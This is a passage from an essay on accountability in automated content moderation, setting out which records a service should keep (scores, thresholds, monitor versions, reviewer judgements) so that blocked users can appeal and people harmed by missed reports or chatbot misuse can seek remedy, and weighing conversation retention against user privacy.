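A user who contests an automatic block needs to know what the service blocked, when, and under which rule. The service should keep the text the monitor read, the score, the threshold and the monitor's version. It can then check whether a newer version would give the same result, and whether the user belongs to a group the monitor often flags wrongly. An appeals reviewer should see the exact threshold, but the user doesn't need to.

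A ranked queue needs more records because a person's judgement comes between the score and the outcome:

- the case's score, its place on the list and the cut-off that day
- any severity weight or priority rule that moved it
- whether a reviewer opened it, and how much of the conversation they read
- the reviewer's judgement before and after seeing the score, with reasons
- the action that followed and the result of any appeal

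With these records, a banned user can argue that the reviewer misread the conversation or merely copied the monitor. When a reviewer reads a conversation and dismisses the case, the user usually never finds out. A service could tell these users afterwards, unless that would reveal an investigation. Or it could publish how often it reads harmless conversations, by country and language.

People harmed by a miss are in a weaker position because there may be no decision to appeal. Suppose someone reports a fake profile that uses their photographs, and the profile's owner defrauds the person's relatives before a reviewer reads the report. The monitor may have scored the report too low, managers may have given impersonation too little weight, or the ranking may have been right but the platform had too few reviewers. Each cause has a different remedy, so the platform needs to keep the score, the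 weight and the cut-off even for reports that nobody reads. It should also tell the person that the report is still unread and let them add evidence that could move it up the list.

Someone harmed by a chatbot user has usually reported nothing, and learns of the conversation only if the police or a court obtains it. A service could keep the score, date and monitor version of each conversation that no reviewer read, for as long as it keeps the text. These records would show whether a dangerous conversation scored just below the cut-off for review or far below it. Keeping the text of every conversation for years would answer more questions, but it would also mean storing the private conversations of millions of harmless users. A better compromise is to keep the text for a limited period and extend that period once someone complains or the police ask.
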